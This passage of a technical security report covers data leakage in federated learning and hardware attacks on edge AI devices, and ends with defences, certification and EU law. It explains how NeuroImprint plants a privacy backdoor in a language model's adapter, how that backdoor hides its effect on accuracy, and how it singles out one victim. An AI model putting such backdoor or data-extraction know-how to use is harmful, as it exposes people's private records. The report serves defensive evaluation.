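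Li and Li also let devices make several passes through their data before sending an update. On GPT-2, the score for matching words was 99.1 after two passes and 95.7 after 20. The score probably stayed high partly because the learning rate (the size of each training step) was small. If the weights hardly move, every step produces nearly the same gradient as the first, and the total remains easy to interpret. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the score after ten passes was 99.8. This weakens the argument that local training protects text, since fine-tuning often uses small learning rates. But the test covered only one small model and one set of film reviews, and the model was trained to classify text, not to generate it.

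Sending smaller updates doesn't necessarily prevent leakage. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes a passive attack on text that also works when devices train only LoRA matrices or adapters. With such small updates, an embedding can change in some directions without affecting the gradient. The attack penalises movement in those directions, which keeps the search from drifting towards the wrong words.

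*Breaking the Privacy Promise* shows how a server can design an image model so that its LoRA updates reveal more. The model cuts a picture into patches and uses position codes to record where each patch belongs. LoRA training normally leaves these codes fixed, so an attacker may recover the right patches in the wrong places. The server therefore adds extra position codes to almost every layer and has the devices train them. For single small photographs, this raised the PSNR from 15.8 to 25.9. When devices held 16 images and made one or two passes in small batches, the improved attack scored only 13.1 to 13.6, so the sceptics' point about local steps largely holds here. The researchers call this server honest because it follows the announced procedure, but a server that chooses a design to expose data is closer to an active one.

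### A model that memorises its training data

Du and colleagues excluded active servers because devices could easily notice the tampering. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroImprint, an attack that is harder to notice. The server turns an adapter beside the embedding table into a privacy backdoor, a hidden change that makes the model store its training data.

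The adapter converts each text into a single number, and each memorisation neuron responds only to numbers in its own narrow range. If one neuron covers 0 to 1 and another covers 1 to 2, texts with the numbers 0.4 and 1.7 update different neurons. When a neuron responds to only one text, only that text changes its weights and bias, so other samples and later steps don't mix into the update. After training, the server divides the change in the neuron's weights by the change in its bias to recover the text's embeddings.

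In the main tests, each device trained on 800 texts in 16 steps, and the adapter had 2,000 memorisation neurons. Shi and colleagues report recovering 59% to 79% of the victim's texts, although one combination of model and data gave 53%. These figures are plausible, because about 67% of the texts would have a range to themselves if they fell into the ranges at random. With simple gradient descent, the recovered texts were almost exact. With AdamW, the usual method for training language models, many small words were wrong, but names and facts were often correct.

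The adapter hides its effect by adding the same number to every entry of an embedding. In many models, the next operation subtracts the average, which removes the addition. For example, adding 5 to each entry of (1, 2, 3) gives (6, 7, 8), and both become (−1, 0, 1) after the subtraction. The cancellation can't be perfect throughout training, because an adapter with no effect on the error would receive no gradient to record. But in one comparison, GPT-2 sorted news stories with 84.5% accuracy with the backdoor and 84.7% without it.

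The attacker needs example texts to set the ranges. When the researchers prepared the attack with general questions and used it on medical ones, recovery fell to 25% with simple gradient descent and 47% with AdamW.

| Attack | Condition it removes from the sceptics' case | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| SOMP | Text leaks only after a few local steps or from small batches | The test with many passes used one small model and one dataset |
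| Extra position codes | LoRA updates contain too little information to reveal images | The server must choose the design, and several local steps weaken the attack |
| NeuroImprint | Tampering is obvious, and long training or large groups protect the data | Devices must accept an unusual adapter |

### How secure aggregation works and fails

Secure aggregation lets the server add up updates without seeing the individual ones. Suppose two devices hold the updates 5 and 3 and share a secret random number, 7, called a mask. One device adds the mask and sends 12, and the other subtracts it and sends −4. When the server adds the two messages, the mask cancels, and the server learns only the total, 8. Real protocols mask every number in an update, usually with a different mask for each pair of devices. They also use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so a masked value looks completely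 random.

This defence works well against FedLeak. The attack was much weaker when the server saw the sum of two devices' updates, and it failed with three, whose combined update covered 576 images. But the protection added 702 seconds to each round on each device and 794 seconds on the server, while the training itself took 2.6 seconds. Fan and colleagues used a protocol from 2017, and researchers have since developed more efficient ones.

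The group must be large enough, and its members must be independent. If the device holding 3 works with the server, the server can subtract 3 from 8 and learn that the other device holds 5. A server can do the same by filling a group with fake devices whose updates it knows.

A sum can also expose individuals even when no one cheats. Real updates are long lists of numbers. If one device holds (5, 0) and the other (0, 3), the sum is (5, 3), which contains both values unchanged. This can happen when only one device has a rare word or an image that activates a particular neuron. The participant attack in the previous section recovered exact sentences from an average of four devices' gradients.

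An active server can create this situation deliberately. In NeuroImprint, the server sends the victim the working backdoor and sends everyone else a version whose memorisation neurons almost never respond, so the other devices contribute almost nothing to those neurons' weights. In the example, the 3 becomes 0 and the total reveals the 5. Recovery was about the same with 5 devices as with 25, so a larger group is no defence unless devices can check that they all received the same model.

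### What epsilon promises

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result. The device computes a gradient for each sample and clips it, shrinking it if it is longer than a set limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The device then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit, to mask each sample's contribution. If the server adds the noise instead, it receives the unprotected updates first.

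The privacy parameter epsilon (ε) describes how strong the protection is. If two training runs differ only in whether they include your data, any result can be at most *e*^ε times as likely in one run as in the other, apart from a small allowance called delta. Ignoring delta, if an attacker starts with a 50% belief that you took part, the result can raise that belief to at most 73% when ε is 1, and to at most 99.995% when ε is 10.

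Each round uses up some of the privacy protection, so an operator needs the ε for the whole training run. It also matters whether the guarantee covers an image or a patient, because a per-image guarantee is much weaker for a patient who appears in 50 images.

Fan and colleagues tested FedLeak against differential privacy combined with Soteria, a method that hides selected parts of the gradient. Some image content remained visible at an ε of 1,000 or more, and the images were fully protected only at 100 or below. Although the noise stopped this attack, an ε of 100 is too weak a guarantee to rule out a better one, because it allows a change in the protected data to make an output about 10⁴³ times more likely.

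The noise also reduces accuracy. With 12 local steps and no defence, the tissue classifier was about 85% accurate. Fan and colleagues tested defences separately, including differential privacy, and found that accuracy was only around 50% when the defpreces lowered FedLeak's PSNR to 10. They also cite a larger image classifier that reached about 10% accuracy on ImageNet at an ε of 71.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* offers a partial explanation. For a simplified training problem, doubling the noise doubles the guaranteed distance between the original data and any reconstruction, but quadruples the possible loss in the model's performance. Real neural networks don't meet all the assumptions behind this result, so it is only a rough guide.

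### Why compression, batch size and ad hoc noise are weaker

Clipping alone does little to prevent leakage, because it shortens a gradient without changing its direction, and many attacks compare only directions. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, reconstructions scored 0.79 for structural similarity (1 means identical) without a defence and 0.77 with clipping.

Compression is harder to judge. Du and colleagues found that rounding each number in the update to 2 bits stopped the attacks they tested and reduced accuracy by at most 5%. In Fan and colleagues' tests with one local step, rounding was the only defence that fully stopped FedLeak, but accuracy was only 10%. Fan and colleagues tested 1 and 4 bits but not 2, so the results don't contradict each other, and it is unclear whether 2 bits would stop FedLeak. Sending only the largest entries is riskier than rounding because these entries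 reveal the most. FedLeak worked about as well with the top 20% of entries as with the full gradient.

Larger batches reduce leakage only gradually. Increasing the batch from 16 to 64 lowered FedLeak's PSNR from 18.4 to 16.1 on lung and colon tissue, and from 23.4 to 22.2 on skin images. For images, taking more local steps seems to be a better trade-off. Going from one step to 12 lowered PSNR by about five points and accuracy from about 90% to 85%. SOMP's results suggest that text would benefit much less.

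Ad hoc noise can stop a particular attack too. In a test on single texts, increasing the noise 50-fold reduced SOMP's word score from 78.1 to 9.6, but Li and Li did not measure the effect on the model's accuracy. Without clipping, such noise also guarantees no ε, because an unusual sample can have a gradient large enough to stand out. *A Unified Control Framework* proposes adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, which disturbs training less. This may well be a better compromise, but it doesn't limit one person's influence the way differential privacy does.

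These measures are worth using when their drawbacks are small. Their shared weakness is that researchers judge them by whether current attacks fail, and FedLeak shows that a better search can quickly overturn that result.

### Decisions before launch

An operator should begin by deciding whom to trust. A group of hospitals that runs its own server may accept that its staff could inspect individual updates. A phone maker should probably not ask its users to accept the same risk. The operator should also consider whether to trust the other participants, who receive each new model, and whoever supplies the pretrained model and its adapters.

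If participants don't trust the server with individual updates, they need secure aggregation, with a minimum group size enforced by the devices. Aggregating updates from three devices stopped FedLeak, but three is too few if two of them might cooperate with the server. An independent party should also confirm that the devices are real. If the combined update could still expose a person, each device should add noise to its update before masking it.

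Devices then need a way to check the model they receive. The safest arrangement is to fix the model's design in the signed app, so the server can send new weights but not new layers or activation functions. An outside reviewer should examine that design for features that make leakage easier, such as extra position codes or a trainable adapter beside the embedding table.

Devices should also use a channel the server doesn't control to compare hashes of the models they receive. This would reveal a server that sends one victim a special version, but not one that sends everybody the same backdoor. Shi and colleagues therefore also recommend looking for repeated rows of weights and unusual biases. Measuring accuracy would probably expose MineGrad's sabotaged model, but not NeuroImprint. Server attestation can add some assurance if someone other than the server's operator controls the building.

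Before launch, the operator should run the whole job with substitute data and record what the server and the participants would receive. The test should include the device with the least data, the smallest permitted group and the lowest learning rate, in both early and late rounds. It should use FedLeak for images, plus the cascading attack if the first layer is suitable, and DAGER and SOMP for text. The testers should also send the devices a tampered model to see whether they reject it.

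The substitute data should contain invented secrets, such as names with account numbers, and some unusual images. An average score can hide a complete leak of one record, so the testers should examine the best reconstructions and check whether the private details are correct. As a control, they also need to run the same attack on an update from unrelated data, to show how much of a convincing face or sentence comes from the attacker's image generator or language model.

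The operator should write down the stopping rule before seeing any results. The launch should stop if even one invented secret or recognisable person appears in the attack's output but not in the control's. It should also stop if a device accepts the tampered model, or if the noise makes the model useless at the chosen ε. A clean result is weaker evidence than a failure, because if the attacks recover none of 300 planted records, the true recovery rate could still be about 1%, and a better attack may follow. Launches involving medical records or private messages should therefore require secure aggregation and a meaningful ε for the whole job, even if every attack fails.

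## What to fix first on edge devices, embedded controllers and federated fleets

Few manufacturers or operators can afford every defence, so they have to decide which weaknesses to fix first. The weakness behind the most impressive demonstration is often not the most urgent. A laboratory may need weeks to read one device's emissions, while an open debug port can expose a whole product line to anyone who buys a single unit.

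### How to rank the weaknesses

PSA Certified, a scheme run by the industry body GlobalPlatform to certify chips for connected devices, scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another device. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) bases the scores on time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and the number of devices needed. Inside knowledge and the number of devices add no points in one example, where a glitch gets past secure boot.

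| | Finding the attack | Repeating it with a shared key | Repeating it without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 3 | Up to an hour: 0 | Up to a day: 3 |
| Skill | Expert: 5 | None: 0 | Moderate: 2 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Standard: 2 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 9 |

The complete attack scores 13 if the glitch exposes a key that all devices share, and 20 if the attacker has to glitch every target. The difference looks modest, but it can decide whether an attack is worth the trouble. If finding an attack costs *F* and each repetition costs *R*, the average cost of attacking *n* devices is

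*F*/*n* + *R*

Suppose finding the glitch costs €20,000, and attacking each device then costs another €5 if they all share a key, or €500 if they don't. For 1,000 devices, the average cost is €25 per device with a shared key and €520 without one. If the data on each device is worth €100 to a thief, the attack becomes profitable at the 211th device with a shared key and never becomes profitable without one.

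The scores measure difficulty and leave out harm, so a full ranking needs five questions:

1. **Value:** What could the attacker learn or change, and how bad would that be?
2. **Access:** Can a realistic attacker get close enough, or run a program on the device?
3. **Cost per device:** Once somebody has worked out the attack, how much effort does the next device take?
4. **Spread:** Does one success expose the whole product line?
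5. **Repair:** Can the maker fix the flaw after sale?

A weakness is a top priority if the loss would be serious, a realistic attacker has the access, and one successful attack would compromise other devices too. Between two similar weaknesses, the one that no update can fix takes priority. Expensive attacks on single devices usually come last, unless a device holds something unusually valuable, such as a politician's medical conversations. It is better not to combine these five factors into one score, because a worthless secret could then rank highly just for being easy to steal.

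The three cases below are invented, including their budgets and time estimates.

### A clinic device with a small language model

A company sells 300 desktop devices that turn consultations into medical notes. Each device runs a language model with a billion weights that the company has fine-tuned, and sits in a consulting room within reach of patients and cleaners. The company can put 40 working days into security and spend €15 per device on it.

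| Rank | Weakness | What an attacker gains | Cost per device | Does it spread? | Can an update fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Readable storage | Saved conversations and the weights | Low, after a theft | The weights are the same everywhere | Mostly |
| 2 | Open debug port or recovery mode | The same, plus control of the software | Low | Yes, if devices share keys | Sometimes |
| 3 | Unsigned model file | False medical notes | Low, with write access | Yes, if the attacker reaches the update server | Usually |
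| 4 | Radio emissions that reveal words | Parts of new conversations | High | No, though the attacker can reuse the training | Only partly |
| 5 | Radio emissions that reveal weights | The fine-tuned model | Impractical at present | Yes | Only partly |

Readable storage is a higher priority than emissions because a thief needs only a few minutes in the room and may leave with months of conversations. The Raspberry Pi attack, by contrast, recovered only single words, and only in a laboratory.

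The quickest measures are deleting each conversation once the note is in the clinic's records and closing the ports, which take five days of work each. Encrypting the storage with a different key for each device takes 15 days, and signing the model and checking it at every start takes eight. Trying to break into a finished unit takes the last seven days. The €15 buys a locked case with a switch that detects when the case is opened.

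The company accepts that someone who gets into the case and leaves a probe there might recover some words, and that a skilled thief might glitch the processor and obtain that device's key. Neither attack would unlock the storage on the other 299 devices, but the glitch could still expose the weights they all share.

### A factory sensor with a classifier on a microcontroller

Another company has sold 50,000 vibration sensors that warn when a motor bearing is about to fail. Every sensor contains the same secret key for checking updates. The company has 30 working days and can't add parts.

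1. **The shared update key comes first.** An attacker who extracts it from one sensor could write false firmware for all of them and suppress the warnings.
2. **The debug port is second.** A competitor can buy a sensor, connect to the port and copy the classifier.
3. **Corrupted weights are third.** A glitch or worn-out flash could make a sensor miss a failing bearing, but this affects one sensor at a time.
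4. **Power measurements are fourth.** They could also reveal the classifier, but they take more skill than using an open port.

The company spends 15 days replacing the shared key with signatures, so that each sensor holds only a public key. It should send this update to existing sensors soon, because anyone who extracts the old key first could send their own update. Closing the debug port on new sensors takes four days. The company then spends six days on checking the weights against a hash and running stored test signals, and the last five days looking for other secrets that two sensors share.

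The company accepts the risk that a competitor could copy the classifier by measuring power draw. This is realistic, unlike extracting a billion weights from the clinic device. Batina and colleagues needed at most 50,000 traces per weight for an image classifier on a similar processor, and a sensor that classifies ten signals a second would produce that many in under an hour and a half. But a copy would mainly save the competitor some training costs, while a missed warning could injure someone. If the classifier were the main reason customers bought the sensor, shuffling the order of the calculations would be worth part of the budget.

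### Hospitals that train a model together

Six hospitals train a model to find tumours in lung scans, and a university runs the server. The smallest hospital has 200 scans. The group has 60 working days and half an hour of extra computing per nightly round, and it is willing to lose three percentage points of accuracy.

The greatest risk is that the university, or an intruder on its server, inspects individual updates. This requires no physical access, works against every hospital and leaves no sign. Fan and colleagues' attack worked on simulated devices that held just as few images. Once a scan has leaked, a patch cannot undo it. An altered model from the server can reveal more, but it ranks second because the hospitals have a chance of noticing it. The combined update ranks third, since it might expose an unusual patient to the other hospitals. Probes and glitches come last because the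 computers are in guarded rooms.

The group spends 20 days on secure aggregation that works only when all six hospitals take part. Even the older protocol in Fan and colleagues' experiment added about 25 minutes per round, which fits the budget, though a larger model would take longer. The group also spends 10 days fixing the model's design and comparing hashes, 10 days adding noise for differential privacy, and 20 days running trial attacks with invented patients.

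With so few hospitals, a meaningful ε may well reduce accuracy by more than three points. The group would then have to accept a less accurate model or cancel the launch, and it should not quietly choose a weaker ε. The group also accepts that a round stops if one hospital loses its connection, and that five hospitals working with the university could isolate the sixth hospital's noisy update.

### When the model is public or the room is locked

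| Case | If the model is public | If the hardware is in a locked room |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic device | Weight theft drops off the list. Emissions that reveal words matter more, because attackers can practise on the same model. | Theft and probes fall. Software updates, the clinic's network and service visits come first. |
| Factory sensor | Copying the classifier drops off the list. The update key stays first. | Installed sensors are safer, but a competitor can still buy one and open it. |
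| Hospitals | The server stays first. Noise matters more, because anyone can examine the finished model. | The server stays first, because its operator has the key to the room. |

A public model still needs a signature, since an attacker can download it and prepare a convincing altered version.

### What attackers have done outside laboratories

The weaknesses with the clearest evidence of real use can be exploited without new research. Criminals have exploited login flaws in servers' management controllers, and intelligence agencies reportedly altered network equipment in transit. Owners have used the flaw in Nvidia's Tegra start-up code on their own devices, in one case for a repair. Investigators allege that smugglers relabelled Nvidia chips, though apparently to evade export rules rather than to spy on buyers.

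For most of the other attacks, the public evidence seems to consist of demonstrations. These attacks include Rowhammer on GPUs, boards that tap server memory, hidden circuits in AI accelerators, glitched classifiers, gradient inversion, and the recovery of weights or prompts from emissions. Some demonstrations used commercial products, which makes them more convincing than simulations, but they don't show that anyone has been attacked this way outside a test.

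Mohammadi and colleagues argue that model theft is more than a theoretical risk, citing the suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models, though they acknowledge that nobody has confirmed a theft. The suspected copying involved learning from the models' answers, which requires no access to their hardware, so it is weak evidence for hardware and side-channel attacks.

The lack of reports is more reassuring for some attacks than for others. Mohammadi and colleagues note that active attacks often leave traces, while passive ones are hard to detect. Rowhammer and glitching tend to cause errors or crashes, so widespread use of either would probably have been noticed. A probe that only records signals, or a federated server that copies updates, might go unnoticed.

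If 100 attacks had taken place and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 1 in 38,000. If each had only a 1% chance, it would be 37%, so a lack of public reports would be very weak evidence that no attacks had taken place.

A passive attack can still come to light later if someone uses the stolen secrets, for example by selling a copied model or blackmailing a patient. The absence of known cases is therefore some evidence against large-scale criminal use, but hardly any against use by a state that keeps what it learns to itself. Criminals also have little reason to measure emissions while passwords and unencrypted storage are easier targets. That may change as manufacturers fix those weaknesses.

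### What PSA Certified and SESIP test

PSA Certified focuses on a chip's root of trust, which handles functions such as secure boot, key storage and attestation. SESIP, a European standard, is broader and can cover hardware, an operating system or a software library, but it evaluates the platform beneath an application, not the finished product. GlobalPlatform's *Why SESIP?* (2026) reports close to 300 PSA certificates for more than 100 companies. GlobalPlatform maintains both schemes, so it has an interest in presenting them well.

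PSA Certified Level 2 allows 25 working days for an evaluation and requires the chip to resist attacks that score up to 15. The attacker may take chips apart while preparing but must carry out the final attack remotely. Level 3 allows 35 days, includes physical attacks on the target and raises the limit to 20. Level 4 raises it to 24. A chip fails if any attack within the range succeeds. GlobalPlatform's example of tapping external memory scores 21, so a Level 3 certificate would not cover it.

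The *Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms (SESIP)* (2023) has five levels. The first relies on the maker's own evidence. At the second, a laboratory attacks the product without seeing its source code, and at the third it also examines the design or code. The fourth and fifth require resistance to stronger attackers. Every evaluation must consider an attacker who has only remote access, but physical attacks on the target are optional. The standard gives doorbells and outdoor cameras as examples for this option, so a buyer of such a device should check that the maker chose it.

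Neither PSA Certified nor SESIP routinely tests whether a running model leaks its weights or its users' data. The worked side-channel examples in PSA Certified's attack guide concern encryption keys, and the scheme excludes application software, which would normally include the model. SESIP calls for confidentiality of users' stored data, but makes it optional for code and does not mention model weights in its list of typical assets. A certified chip can therefore protect an encrypted model in storage while the accelerator leaks it during use.

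A maker can ask for more than the standard evaluation. GlobalPlatform describes its attack list as a set of examples, and a SESIP scheme may accept extra requirements for a particular product. For example, a requirement could state that an attacker with a million traces must not recover the classifier's weights.

A device built from certified parts is not automatically secure. By default, a product made from a SESIP2 part and a SESIP5 part can claim only SESIP2 overall. GlobalPlatform also warns that a component outside the tested boundary can leave a gap that the certificate doesn't show. An AI accelerator could easily fall outside that boundary.

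CENELEC's draft European standard *prEN 50764:2026* (2026) sets requirements for smartcards and secure elements, including resistance to strong physical attacks. It could help a buyer judge the security chip that protects a model's key, but not the processor that runs the model.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to most hardware and software on the EU market that can connect to a device or network. It came into force in December 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

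The main product rules of the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* lists secure design, a risk assessment, and at least five years of vulnerability handling, or less if the product has a shorter expected life. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

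Products sold before that date are generally exempt from the design rules unless the maker changes them substantially. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that the reporting duty still applies to them, even after support ends.

The CRA covers the factory sensor if it connects to a network. The CRA may not cover the clinic's note-taking device, because it exempts medical devices, but the company would have to check whether the device legally counts as one. The hospitals' own training software probably isn't covered if they don't supply it commercially, but software they buy for the project may be.

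The CRA sets general duties and does not appear to prescribe a test for leakage of weights or prompts. A maker should still include such leakage in the risk assessment if strangers can reach the device. The CRA's mandatory reports will probably reveal little about passive attacks. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone has used it without the owner's permission. A laboratory demonstration alone does not trigger a report, and a listening probe may leave no evidence.

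### What a reviewer should ask for

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The parts and firmware are genuine | Purchase records, and firmware copied from the device and compared with the maker's release | Labels, or the device's own report |
| Opening one device does not expose the rest | An independent attempt to use one unit's secrets on another | A statement that the keys are encrypted |
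| Debug and recovery modes are closed | Attempts on a unit bought through normal channels | Tests on a development board |
| The device rejects altered software | Attempts to load a changed model, changed firmware and an old signed version | A datasheet that mentions secure boot |
| Emissions do not reveal secrets | TVLA results for the model that ships, with the number of traces and probe position, and separate tests for inputs and weights | A pass without the number of traces |
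| Training updates do not expose patients | Results of trial attacks with invented records, the minimum group size, and ε for the whole job | An average image-quality score |
| The maker can repair flaws | The end date of support and a demonstration of replacing a leaked key | A general promise of updates |

Leakage tests need to use the actual device. Horváth and colleagues found that physical attacks on neural networks depend heavily on the hardware, so a good result on one chip is weak evidence that another is secure.

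If the maker presents a certificate, the reviewer should read the security target, the document that defines what the laboratory tested. It shows whether the evaluation included physical attackers and which conditions the device maker must meet, such as disabling a debug port. The reviewer should also check the version and date, because SESIP certificates last five years and a security update can replace the version the laboratory examined.

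The maker should also list in writing the risks it has accepted, with a reason for each. A missing leakage test may be acceptable for a device in a guarded room, but a secret key that opens every unit is a reason to reject the device in any setting, because an attacker can buy a unit and work on it elsewhere.
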